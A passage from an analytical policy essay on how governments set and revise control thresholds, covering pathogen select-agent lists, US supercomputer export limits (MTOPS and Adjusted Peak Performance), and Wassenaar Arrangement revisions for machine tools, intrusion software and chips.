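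The largest effect was on efficiency. Research spending per paper rose to about two to five times its level before 2002.

The rules don't account for all of this. The government greatly increased spending on biodefence after the anthrax letters, and some of the money went to new laboratories and to scientists who were new to the subject. Papers usually appear years after a grant, so output per dollar would have fallen for a while under any rules. *Klebsiella* research, the control, had neither the new rules nor the surge in money, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. A count of papers also doesn't measure their quality or include studies that scientists never began.

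Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, describes a broader concern from the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that the rules might slow work on vaccines and treatments and leave the public more vulnerable. They favoured a very short list. HHS argues that the benefits of its safeguards greatly exceed the costs, noting that the 2001 anthrax attacks cost the Postal Service $2 billion in revenue and another $3 billion for decontamination and equipment. But those figures cover only the cost of an attack, and HHS would also need to estimate how much each entry on the list reduces the chance of one. Pillai and colleagues found a middle group of agents whose need for strict controls was unclear, and removing agents in that group would probably do the most good for the least risk.

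### From named agents to kinds of research

Other American rules have moved away from short lists. An earlier policy on dual-use research, meaning research that someone could misuse to cause harm, applied to 15 agents and seven types of experiment. In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a replacement that covered all select agents and many other dangerous pathogens. The new policy also created a separate category for work that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. It defined this category by the expected result of the work, not by a list of starting organisms.

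The broader policy would have covered more of the research that matters, but it was harder to apply. A scientist can check in seconds whether an agent is on a list, but the scientist and a review committee have to use judgement to predict the result of an experiment, and two committees may disagree.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump issued an executive order directing the office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined by outcomes and possible consequences, with no list of agents. The National Institutes of Health asked scientists to identify projects that might fit the definition and suspended some of them. The September 2025 deadline passed without a new policy, so laboratories had a broad definition without detailed rules for applying it.

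Companies that make DNA to order face the same choice between names and functions. The select agent rules cover genetic material, including synthetic material, that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus or that encodes a listed toxin in its toxic form. But the 2026 law article *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that for organisms the rules extend only to whole genomes.

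Many DNA companies therefore screen orders against databases of known sequences. HHS guidance from 2010 focused on select agents, and a 2023 revision added "sequences of concern", which can contribute to disease or toxicity even if they come from an unlisted organism. Researchers have already tested screening against known sequences with AI-designed proteins. In 2024 the White House published a framework under which federally funded laboratories would have to buy from companies that screen. The 2025 order called for a revised version within 90 days, and that deadline passed too.

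## Limits set by what the market sells: computer export controls

Anthrax is about as dangerous now as it was when the United States first listed it, but computers get faster every year. A machine that American officials classed as a supercomputer in early 1993 was far slower than an ordinary desktop of 2004. Export officials therefore kept raising the threshold for controlling computers, usually to just above the speed of machines that manufacturers expected to sell within months.

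Governments worry about fast computers because they are useful for designing nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft and for breaking codes. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, dates the issue to the mid-1970s, when the American company Cray Research introduced the first supercomputers. In his account, controls worked until the mid to late 1980s because the machines were large, few existed, and owners depended on the manufacturer for long-term support, so a secret buyer could hardly obtain one or keep it running. Then cheaper kinds of computer began to reach similar speeds.

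### A lower and an upper bound

In the mid-1990s the Clinton administration had to decide how far to relax the controls, and the Departments of Commerce and Defense commissioned a study from Stanford University. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, tested possible thresholds against two bounds:

- The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computers that governments can no longer control.
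- The upper bound is the speed that important military applications need.

A threshold below the lower bound makes exporters apply for licences without keeping the machines from anyone, and one above the upper bound lets foreign weapon designers buy what they need. A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), sets out three premises that must hold for the controls to work: some important security problems require fast computers, some country of concern has the skills to use them, and the computers have features that make control possible.

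A government can track a few room-sized computers that need regular visits from the manufacturer, but it can't track small, cheap ones sold by thousands of dealers, especially if the owner can make them faster later by adding processors.

Harold Johnson of the GAO summarised the 1995 estimates at a September 1998 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). The Stanford researchers put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in 1995 and expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997. They found many military applications at about 7,000 MTOPS and more above 10,000. A threshold of 7,000 in 1997 would therefore have given up control over the first group but still protected the second. According to GAO's summary, they thought that trying to control anything below 7,000 would cost too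 much and harm the credibility of the whole system.

The lower bound rises every year, while the upper bound for a particular task stays roughly the same, so the two eventually cross. Suppose that ordinary computers reach 12,000 MTOPS and a weapon-design calculation needs 10,000. A threshold of 10,000 would require licences for machines that anyone can get, and a threshold of 12,000 would let designers buy a fast enough machine without a licence. No threshold avoids both problems, so a speed limit can no longer keep that calculation out of designers' reach. But military tasks need many different speeds, so the bounds cross for one task at a time. Officials can nearly always find some task that still needs a faster machine, which gives them a reason to keep a control at a higher level.

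The upper bound is also hard to measure. The Stanford researchers recorded the machines on which American scientists had run each application, but warned that slower machines might also have worked. The White House similarly noted in 1999 that users tend to buy the fastest computer they can afford. The true upper bounds may therefore have been lower than the recorded speeds. If so, some had already fallen below the lower bound.

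### How MTOPS measured a computer

Manufacturers calculated a computer's MTOPS score from its design, without timing the computer on real work. They took the number of operations each processor could theoretically perform per second, adjusted it for the length of the numbers involved, and combined the results for all the processors.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives manufacturers' estimates of the MTOPS scores of computers using Intel's Pentium III Xeon, a chip for business computers. A single 550-megahertz chip scored 1,283. Each additional chip in the same computer added about 1,100, so a computer with eight scored 8,983. A single 750-megahertz chip scored 1,750, which was 36 percent higher than the 550-megahertz chip's score, in proportion to the increase in clock speed.

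A computer often spends much of its time waiting for data. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that the MTOPS formula left out the time needed to fetch data from memory and the speed of the connections between parts. In December 1997, officials, manufacturers and academics compared MTOPS scores with the performance of real systems and found that the scores could be off by a factor of two. They expected the gap to grow as designs changed.

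The formula caused particular trouble for national security officials because it made some ordinary computers look more important than they were. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips had begun to perform very quickly for sound and video. These operations contribute little to scientific simulation, and counting them could overstate a computer's scientific performance by up to a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the Commerce Department's export control office.

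The formula also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, which suits problems such as modelling airflow around an aircraft. The government most wanted to control these specialised machines, yet an off-the-shelf system could get a similar score.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates export controls, had agreed to the previous December. APP counts only floating-point operations on numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind of arithmetic that most scientific simulations use. The formula is

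APP = Σ (*W* × *R*)

where *R* is a processor's peak rate in trillions of these operations per second (teraflops), and *W* is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The sum runs over all the processors in the computer, and the unit is the weighted teraflop (WT). The new threshold was 0.75 WT.

A computer with 300 ordinary processors, each running at 2 gigahertz and completing four operations per clock cycle, has a peak of 8 billion operations per second per processor, or 2.4 teraflops in total. Its APP is 0.3 × 2.4 = 0.72 WT, just below the threshold. A vector machine with the same peak has an APP of 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16 WT, nearly three times the threshold. The threshold was equivalent to an unweighted peak of 2.5 teraflops for ordinary machines and about 0.83 teraflops for vector machines.

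The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the weights after looking at benchmark tests and a range of applications. It described the weight of 0.3 as a rough approximation, because ordinary systems varied widely in how much of their peak speed they could use. The weights therefore contain a judgement about which applications matter. The formula still improved on MTOPS because it was simpler and separated the machines officials cared about from the rest.

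To convert several minor limits from MTOPS to WT, officials found a chip that had scored about the old value, calculated its APP and rounded up. An anti-terrorism limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s, became 0.00001 WT. A limit of 12,000 MTOPS for some exports to Libya became 0.003 WT, but a limit of 28,000 MTOPS elsewhere in the rules became only 0.002 WT. The old and new measures evidently ranked some machines in a different order, so no single factor can convert the earlier thresholds into APP.

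### A threshold that followed the product catalogue

From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Most of the arguments were about tier 3, which contained about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Every row of the table except the first gives the speed above which a tier 3 buyer needed a licence.

| Date | Threshold | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
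| Autumn 1993 | Definition of a supercomputer raised from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS | American workstation makers needed to compete with European and Asian rivals |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Computers up to 7,000 would soon be uncontrollable |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, and 6,500 for military ones from January 2000 | Computers with eight and four Intel chips were due in mid-2000 |
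| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | Faster mass-market chips were due within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | A 26,000 MTOPS computer was due in early 2001 |
| Early 2001 | 85,000 | Advances in technology |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 Intel Itanium chips were due in early 2002 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | Clusters in China already offered comparable computing power |

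Sources disagree about the first increase in the threshold. Johnston describes a rise from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, but the GAO records a rise to 1,500 in February 1994 and to 2,000 only in January 1996. The difference seems to be that Johnston describes the definition the administration announced, while the GAO describes the level at which exporters needed a licence.

The reasons in the table were often very specific. For example, the 1999 threshold of 12,300 MTOPS was just above 12,251, Intel's estimate for a computer with eight 750-megahertz Xeon chips. Defense and Commerce officials confirmed that they had started from the expected performance of such a machine, so this limit, unlike the IAEA's D-values, came from a manufacturer's plans.

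The threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose from 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 to 190,000 in January 2002, a factor of about 27. On average, it doubled every 15 months. Both figures use the same measure and the same group of buyers, so the comparison does not mix the earlier supercomputer definition with the later licensing rules.

It would have been hard to keep the threshold above ordinary computers without raising it this fast. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktops in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, exporting many of them to a civilian buyer in China would have required a licence.

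Officials did not always update the limits as computers got faster. One rule exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a requirement to notify Congress about certain exports to countries that supported terrorism. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that it had repeatedly overlooked this figure while raising the main threshold, and by then nobody was making a controlled computer that slow.

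In August 2026, the Export Administration Regulations still required licence applications for computers to state the computer's adjusted peak performance (APP). The regulations also set separate limits on AI chips.

### Clusters

The rules applied to each computer separately, but a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. The GAO reported in December 2000 that people had used readily available parts to build clusters with speeds of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the threshold was 28,000. It concluded that the control system was ineffective because it could not stop countries of concern from doing the same. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, already had a cluster. Another Indian facility, which Commerce had named as a risk for weapons work, was advertising its own cluster design.

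The IAEA's sum rule for radioactive sources works because an inspector can count the sources in a storeroom. But an exporter who sells 50 computers to 50 customers cannot know whether somebody will later connect them.

A cluster isn't equivalent to a supercomputer with the same score. Officials at Los Alamos told the GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without the manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. Some calculations are also hard to split between machines because each part constantly needs results from the others. An October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of American supercomputers and concluded that clusters did not justify removing controls from every class of machine.

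The government never settled the question. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that Defense Department officials disagreed, with some thinking clusters had made all the controls ineffective and others thinking foreign builders still faced serious obstacles. The State Department argued that clusters could do the great majority of the work, apart from a few algorithms, and that some of the countries subject to the controls might be among the best at writing the software.

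This disagreement shows a weakness in using a single lower bound. Clusters had raised the bound to at least 70,000 MTOPS for work that splits easily across machines, but it was lower for work that does not, so one threshold could not be right for both. APP partly addressed this problem by giving vector machines a stricter limit.

The GAO also collected twelve ideas for improving or replacing the system, most of which did nothing about clusters:

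- Counting processors would have been simpler than calculating MTOPS, but the industry could not agree on what a processor was.
- A standard speed test such as Linpack would have measured real performance, but the result depended on the buyer's operating system, and manufacturers could have designed computers around the test.
- Remote monitoring needed the owner's cooperation, and could not reveal what the computer was calculating.
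- A licence could have depended on the greatest speed the computer could reach after upgrades. This would have caught a machine sold with one chip and three empty slots, but not a group of machines linked together.

Two other proposals would have tied the threshold to the market automatically. One would have set it at a multiple of the speed of a mass-produced chip, and the other would have required a licence for any computer fast enough to rank among the world's 500 most powerful. One government official objected that a sales index would have no basis in national security. This is a fair objection, but it applies nearly as well to what the government was already doing. A ranking would at least have been public and predictable, though the threshold would have risen every year as the 500th computer on the list got faster. That would have suited a government that wanted to stay ahead of its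 rivals, but not one that wanted to stop them from running a particular weapon calculation.

### What the GAO found

A law passed in November 1997 required the President to justify each change in the tier 3 threshold in a report to Congress. The report had to address whether other countries could supply such computers, all their potential military uses, and how those uses would affect American security. The GAO's audits repeatedly found that the administration had relied on availability and had not properly assessed military use.

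The GAO's 1998 audit examined the 1996 decision to raise the thresholds, which came before the law. Johnson told the Senate hearing that the Stanford study lacked evidence for its claim that computers below 7,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study also had not assessed what countries of concern could do with such computers, although its terms of reference required this. The GAO's analysis suggested that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction, because subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and had to follow American rules.

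The Stanford study's principal author answered that the government did not have enough data for such an assessment. In the 1998 follow-up, he and his colleagues wrote that they had asked the national security agencies which countries could use fast computers for which tasks, and had "received few answers". They recommended that the government start collecting this information. His reply is a better answer to the complaint about military use than to the one about controllability, and the study's central claim concerned controllability.

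The Commerce Department defended the decision, calling the old policy "a relic of the Cold War" and saying that the GAO's idea of foreign availability was too narrow. It argued that computers were spreading through ordinary trade whether or not a foreign company made them. The GAO replied that Commerce itself had told Congress in March 1998 that effective controls depend on levels above foreign availability.

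The 1999 audit covered the increase in the control threshold to 12,300 MTOPS. The White House had justified the increase by saying that such computers were widely available and therefore uncontrollable, but nobody had defined either term. Computers with eight Intel chips had only just reached the market, and their makers said customers had to return to the company for modifications before adding another chip. The Defense Department said manufacturers would produce millions of four- and eight-processor computers, but an industry forecast the department had itself used put sales in 2000 at about 550,000 four-processor computers and under 200,000 eight-processor ones. The Commerce Department replied that the terms required judgement, though it agreed to explore definitions.

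In 2000 the GAO found that the August report had mentioned 22 military uses, whereas the 1998 Stanford study had listed 172 run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Forty-seven of the 172 fell between the old and new civilian thresholds. Defense officials said they had taken their examples from the Stanford study because they lacked the resources for an independent review.

The clearest error was in the justification for the 190,000 MTOPS limit. The White House named ten companies that it said would be selling servers with 32 Itanium chips in early 2002. The GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making them. Some of the others planned to wait until 2003 or later, and others had no plans to make them. Commerce had not formally studied foreign availability, and its officials said the industry had made its case informally. A coalition of computer companies had started the process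 with a letter asking for a change.

Defense officials also told the GAO that the new level was based on the market and what they thought they could control, rather than on the computers' military applications. Computers at or below that level could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

The Commerce Department insisted that its review had been thorough. It acknowledged that the market had developed more slowly than expected, but argued that the legal criteria ignored clustering. It quoted the GAO's own finding from 2000 that clusters had made the controls ineffective. The GAO replied that clusters still required time and effort from their users, which a higher threshold would spare them. The State Department accepted some of the criticism of the procedure but thought it did not affect the conclusion.

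GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) reports similar findings about the change to APP, including that officials could not document how they had arrived at 0.75 WT. Since 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions on their use, and under the new threshold 28 of them could go to countries such as China without a licence or conditions. Defense replied that listing every military use of such a fast-changing technology would be impractical, and that computers last only three to six years. GAO pointed out that a computer the US government no longer wants may still be useful to another country's military.

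The GAO was right about the law, because the administration had a duty to assess military uses and did not ask Congress to remove that duty. The assessment might not have changed the threshold, because if a computer is too widely available to control, knowing that it can help design a submarine does not make it easier to control. But this argument depends on the evidence of availability, and in 2002 that evidence was wrong. An assessment would also have helped the Pentagon prepare for what other countries might do with the machines.

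### What the controls achieved

Critics had evidence that American computers reached the wrong users. In 1997 the public learned that American machines were in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and in Chinese research centres with possible military links. *High Performance Computers*, part of a House Select Committee investigation into technology transfers to China, concluded that China had been using such computers for nuclear weapons work, and that workstations recently acquired from the United States greatly increased the country's computing power.

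The 1996 rules had made such sales easier. Approved licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military. After the discoveries, Congress required exporters to notify Commerce before any tier 3 sale above 2,000 MTOPS. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 1,924 computers for China, of which 48 appeared to need a licence because of a sensitive user. For India, 79 of 113 did. India may have had more sensitive buyers, but Johnson had warned that civilian and military users in China were very hard to tell apart.

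Checks after delivery did little to help. They generally confirmed where a computer was but not what it was doing, and China controlled when American officials could visit. By 2002 Commerce had more than 700 checks outstanding there.

Defenders replied that computers mattered less than the critics assumed. Commerce told the GAO that computers were "not a choke point for military production". McLoughlin and Fergusson note that the first atomic weapons were designed with slide rules, and that a realistic simulation of a nuclear explosion needs data from real tests, which few countries have. The State Department added that the vast majority of weapon-design work could be done on uncontrolled computers, though it might take slightly longer.

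The extra time may matter, however. In 2001 the Department of Energy concluded that computers with an effective performance of at least 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapon designers. Faster machines would let them do more studies in less time, including some that slower machines could not run. Both the threshold and the best clusters were already well above that level. If a cluster could do this work, the two bounds had crossed for nuclear design, and a lower threshold would not have kept the capability from China.

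The administration also argued, less convincingly, that strict controls would damage an industry on which the American military depended. Only about 6 percent of American high-performance computer exports went to tier 3 countries between January 1996 and September 1997. In 2001 Commerce received just 16 licence applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and approved 15. The companies were probably more concerned about future sales in China, which industry representatives had described to officials as the important long-term market.

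The controls were probably most useful in the 1980s, when a supercomputer was rare and useless without its manufacturer's support. Later they may have delayed access to the very fastest machines, and the licence conditions gave officials some influence over how buyers used them. It is unknown how much the controls slowed foreign weapons programmes, because the government did not do the studies that might have shown this. By 2006 the system covered very little. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the change to APP to result in six fewer licence applications for high-performance computers over the next six months, a reduction of about 90 percent.

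## How multilateral control lists are revised

The United States adopted Adjusted Peak Performance for computers only after dozens of other governments had agreed to it. Most Western controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, start from such an agreement. From 1949, the United States and its allies negotiated their lists in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body in Paris that tried to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American nonproliferation group NTI. They disbanded CoCom in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. It now has 42 members, including Russia but not China, and does not name a target country. Its founding text (1996) commits members to control every item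 on a common list. However, *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Mastanduno and colleagues, 2025), which compares CoCom with today's controls, explains that each government decides for itself whether to approve a particular sale.

### What qualifies an item for the list

Members adopted their criteria for dual-use items in 1994 and last amended them in 2005. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compilation of Best Practice Documents* (2018) reprints them. An item must be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Governments then evaluate it against four further criteria:

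- foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get the item from countries outside the Arrangement
- whether governments can control its export effectively
- whether they can specify it clearly and objectively
- whether another regime, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, already controls it

Only the opening requirement is directly about danger. Foreign availability and the ability to control exports effectively affect how much a licence rule could reduce that danger. A missile part is just as dangerous when a country outside the Arrangement sells it freely, but a German licence requirement would then do little to keep it from a determined buyer. The criteria on clear specification and overlap with other regimes are administrative. Customs officers need a description they can match to a product, and exporters should not normally have to check two lists for the same item.

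The criteria are not weighted, so a government that wants to keep a control on an item can stress its military importance, and one whose companies want to sell the item can stress its availability. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, describes a long contest between people who treat dual-use technology as a security problem to be managed from above and people who treat it mainly as something to sell. Members also keep two shorter lists of more sensitive items, and the criteria let them set thresholds for those items "on a case-by-case basis".

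### From a proposal to national law

Leaked American diplomatic cables from 2008 and 2009 show how the yearly cycle worked at the time.

1. **February.** Governments submit proposals to add, change or remove entries.
2. **Spring.** The Experts Group, made up of technical specialists from the member governments, meets for about two weeks. In 2009 it reviewed 53 national proposals and agreed on 15, a record for a spring meeting, according to WikiLeaks' *Cable 09UNVIEVIENNA214* (2009).
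3. **June.** Specialists work on the unresolved proposals for another week or two.
4. **September.** The Experts Group meets again. In 2008 the American delegation won agreement on eight of the ten proposals it had left over from the spring, as WikiLeaks' *Cable 08UNVIEVIENNA559* (2008) records.
5. **December.** The plenary, the yearly meeting of all members, approves the changes that have consensus. A single objection is enough to stop a proposal, though members can agree to continue work on it the following year.

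Each government then has to change its own law. The United States took about five and a half months to implement the December 2014 decisions, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015). The dates of the 2008 and 2022 implementation rules show that it took a year for the 2008 decisions and more than ten months for the 2022 decisions. A proposal that succeeds at the first attempt therefore takes roughly 15 to 22 months to go from submission to American law.

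The European Union is about as slow. The European Commission adopted its update to reflect the 2025 decisions on 14 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026). The Council and the European Parliament then had two months to object, and the new list took effect on 20 November, nearly a year after the plenary. In the meantime, a company in one country may need a licence for a product that a competitor elsewhere can still export without one.

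### Machine tools: replacing the measure

CoCom's best-known scandal involved computer-controlled machine tools, which can cut metal into complex shapes such as ship propellers and engine parts. In 1987 American intelligence analysts discovered unusually advanced propellers on Soviet submarines, which had become quieter and harder to track. Investigators found that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had violated CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union the milling equipment. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling similar machines.

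For years governments decided which machine tools needed a licence based on positioning accuracy, which is how closely a moving part reaches the position set by the controller. At the December 2014 plenary, members replaced this measure with unidirectional positioning repeatability, which is how closely the part returns to the same position each time it approaches from one direction.

JMTBA's *PA と UPRの技術解説書* (2017), a technical guide from the Japanese machine-tool builders' association, explains the reason. The controller can correct systematic errors in software, such as when an uneven screw thread stops the table two thousandths of a millimetre short every time. Software can't correct random errors, which occur because friction in the bearings, seals and covers changes from one movement to the next.

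To measure both attributes, a technician sends the machine to each of several positions repeatedly, then calculates the average error *x̄* and the standard deviation *s* at each one. The formulas are

accuracy = max(*x̄* + 2*s*) − min(*x̄* − 2*s*)

repeatability = max(4*s*)

The accuracy formula takes the extremes over all positions and both directions of travel. Technicians calculate repeatability separately for each direction, and the rule uses the smaller result.

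Suppose a machine's table stops on average 3 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) too far at one end and 2 µm short at the other, with a standard deviation of 0.25 µm everywhere and the same errors in both directions. Its accuracy is (3 + 0.5) − (−2 − 0.5) = 6 µm, and its repeatability is 4 × 0.25 = 1 µm. If the owner corrects the average errors in software, accuracy improves to 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 µm, but repeatability stays at 1 µm. If the accuracy limit were 3 µm, a manufacturer could try to sell the uncorrected machine as harmless and leave the buyer to enter the corrections. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the new measure might close such a loophole.

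For milling and turning machines with five or more axes, the new limit depends on how far the axis travels:

| Length of travel | Repeatability limit |
|---|---|
| Under 1 metre | 1.1 µm |
| 1 metre to under 4 metres | 1.4 µm |
| 4 metres or more | 6 µm |

The machine in the example would need a licence at any length.

JMTBA compared the two measures on 19 machining centres and found that repeatability was approximately 0.333 × accuracy + 0.223 µm. By this formula, the 1.1 µm limit corresponds to an accuracy of about 2.6 µm. The formula explained about 86 percent of the variation in repeatability, so the old and new measures would rank most of these machines in a similar order. The change probably matters most for machines whose accuracy depends heavily on software settings. However, the sample was small and included no machine with more than two metres of travel.

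The new measure also has problems. Random error can vary from day to day, so two tests of the same machine may put it on different sides of a 1.1 µm limit. JMTBA therefore asks its members to follow a common procedure and to keep the surrounding temperature within 1°C of its starting value during an hour of testing. Sellers of used machines may have no repeatability figure. The Wassenaar members discussed estimating one from the accuracy figure, which is generally one to three times as large. But a machine with an accuracy of 3 µm could have a repeatability anywhere from 1 to 3 µm, a range too wide to show whether it needs a licence.

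In 2017 the Nuclear Suppliers Group still used positioning accuracy, calculated with an older formula that uses 3*s* instead of 2*s*. Under that formula the uncorrected machine scores 6.5 µm instead of 6. A manufacturer might therefore have to test the same machine under two definitions for two lists, despite the criterion about overlap.

Even so, the change was an improvement. In the pump example, the regulator could not fix a poor proxy by moving the threshold. The Wassenaar members found a better proxy. It describes the machine itself, and a buyer can't improve the measured value by changing the software.

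### Intrusion software: narrowing a description

Software rarely has an attribute as easy to measure as repeatability, so governments have to describe what a program does. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added controls related to "intrusion software", after reports that companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

The definition of intrusion software covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. Members controlled the systems used to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because every infected laptop that crossed a border would then have raised a licensing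 problem.

Security researchers do much of the same work as attackers. Some companies sell software that imitates attacks to test their customers' defences. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes an exploit, a small program that proves the flaw is real, and explains to the software's maker how the exploit works. Under the 2013 text, that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. A researcher in Boston might then have needed a licence to warn a company in Berlin, and a team responding to an attack might have needed one to share details with colleagues abroad.

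The European Union put the controls into law at the end of 2014. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014) adopted the other decisions from that plenary in August 2014 and promised a separate cybersecurity rule for September. The bureau did not publish a proposal until May 2015. It received hundreds of comments, many from security companies and researchers who objected, and decided to renegotiate the text instead of adopting it.

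In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it) and cyber incident response from the technology control. They also excluded ordinary software updates and adopted the narrower term "command and control" in place of the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software. The United States published its own version in October 2021. It took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

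The narrower text is better for defenders. But its exemptions depend on why people share information and with whom, so an official can't apply them by examining the program alone. The same exploit may be exempt when a researcher sends it to the manufacturer and controlled when a broker sends it to a foreign intelligence agency. This would be hard to avoid with any description of the software, because an attacker and a defender may need the same code.

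### Catch-all controls for unlisted items

A catch-all control requires a licence for an item that is not on any list if the intended use is dangerous. It usually accompanies a list because nobody can name every useful item in advance. In 2003 the Wassenaar members agreed on a common minimum for unlisted dual-use items going to countries under a binding United Nations arms embargo or a relevant regional one. The exporter needs a licence if its government tells it that the item may be intended for a military end use. An exporter that knows of such a use must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

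Suppose a shipyard orders a five-axis milling machine with two metres of travel and a repeatability of 1.5 µm. The list doesn't cover it, because machines with that much travel are controlled only at 1.4 µm or less. If the shipyard is in an embargoed country and the exporter's government learns that it builds warships, the government can still require a licence. Officials therefore don't have to raise the limit to 1.5 µm, which would make every ordinary factory that wants such a machine apply too.

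A catch-all control can reduce false negatives without creating many false positives, but it works only if someone knows what the buyer intends. A buyer who lies convincingly may avoid it, and a company that asks few questions is less likely to learn anything it must report. The Wassenaar Arrangement offers companies a list of warning signs, including whether a product is technically superior to those of established competitors. Governments may define "military end use" for themselves. The suggested definition is use in conjunction with an item on the national military list, so it is open to dispute whether a machine that makes parts for a warship is covered.

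The common minimum also leaves out most countries because they are not under an arms embargo. Members may adopt broader catch-alls, but exporters then face rules that differ between members.

### Revision since 2022

The pandemic prevented the plenary from meeting in 2020 and 2021. By the time it met again, on 30 November 2022, Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine but still had a veto.

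The Stockholm research institute SIPRI reports that the veto stopped several additions to the list, although members still made smaller updates. *Hard Then, Harder Now* adds that Russia used the Arrangement's information sharing to gather intelligence. In January 2024 American and European officials discussed excluding Russia or continuing without it, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Expulsion would be hard because the Arrangement decides by consensus and Russia would presumably object.

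Governments have instead adopted similar controls separately. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and other items. It waived the licence requirement for exporting them to countries with equivalent controls, which gave allies a reason to copy the controls.

Changes to the EU's common list must reflect commitments that member states have accepted under the international regimes or treaties. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) describes how the Commission met this requirement for items that a deadlock had kept off the Wassenaar list. In January 2024 the Commission proposed adding them if the member states first confirmed that they had accepted matching commitments, which they did on 23 May 2025. On 8 September it adopted an update with a new "500 series" of EU-only entries, including quantum computers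 and very fast chips. The legal argument is somewhat strained, since the member states accepted these commitments as Wassenaar participants although the Arrangement itself had never agreed to them. But it lets the EU keep one common list, when each country might otherwise have written its own.

Member states accepted a second group of commitments on 15 April 2026, and the resulting controls took effect that November. The 2025 entries cover chips with a Total Processing Performance (a measure of peak computing power) of at least 6,000. The 2026 update adds data-centre chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000 if their computing power per square millimetre is also high enough. It also adds more chipmaking equipment. Norway, which is outside the EU, normally copies the EU list into its own law.

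The Arrangement still revises less contested entries. At the plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025, members updated entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they judged to have no military significance. The next plenary is scheduled for December 2026 in Vienna.

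Separate controls are probably the only practical way to add technologies that Russia wants to keep off the common list. They are also weaker, because members that don't adopt them can keep selling the technologies. CoCom had the same problem with milling machines, even though most of its members were military allies. Wassenaar's wider membership, which includes India, South Africa and Mexico, has less in common.

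### Whether lists ever shrink

Mastanduno and colleagues argue that export controls tend to grow, however narrowly governments design them. They identify three pressures from the CoCom years:

- Civilian industry supports military power, so officials can find a reason to control almost any advanced technology. In the late 1970s the Pentagon shifted its attention from finished products to the know-how for making them, which is harder to separate into civilian and military kinds.
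- Governments use controls to punish a rival for other behaviour. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States urged its allies to tighten restrictions on personal computers, including common commercial ones.
- Politicians blame officials for dangerous exports more readily than for lost sales, which encourages officials to keep controls just in case.

They see the same growth in American controls on China, which officials had described as a high fence around a "small yard". They expect a longer list to be harder to enforce because officials must process more licences and allies lose patience.

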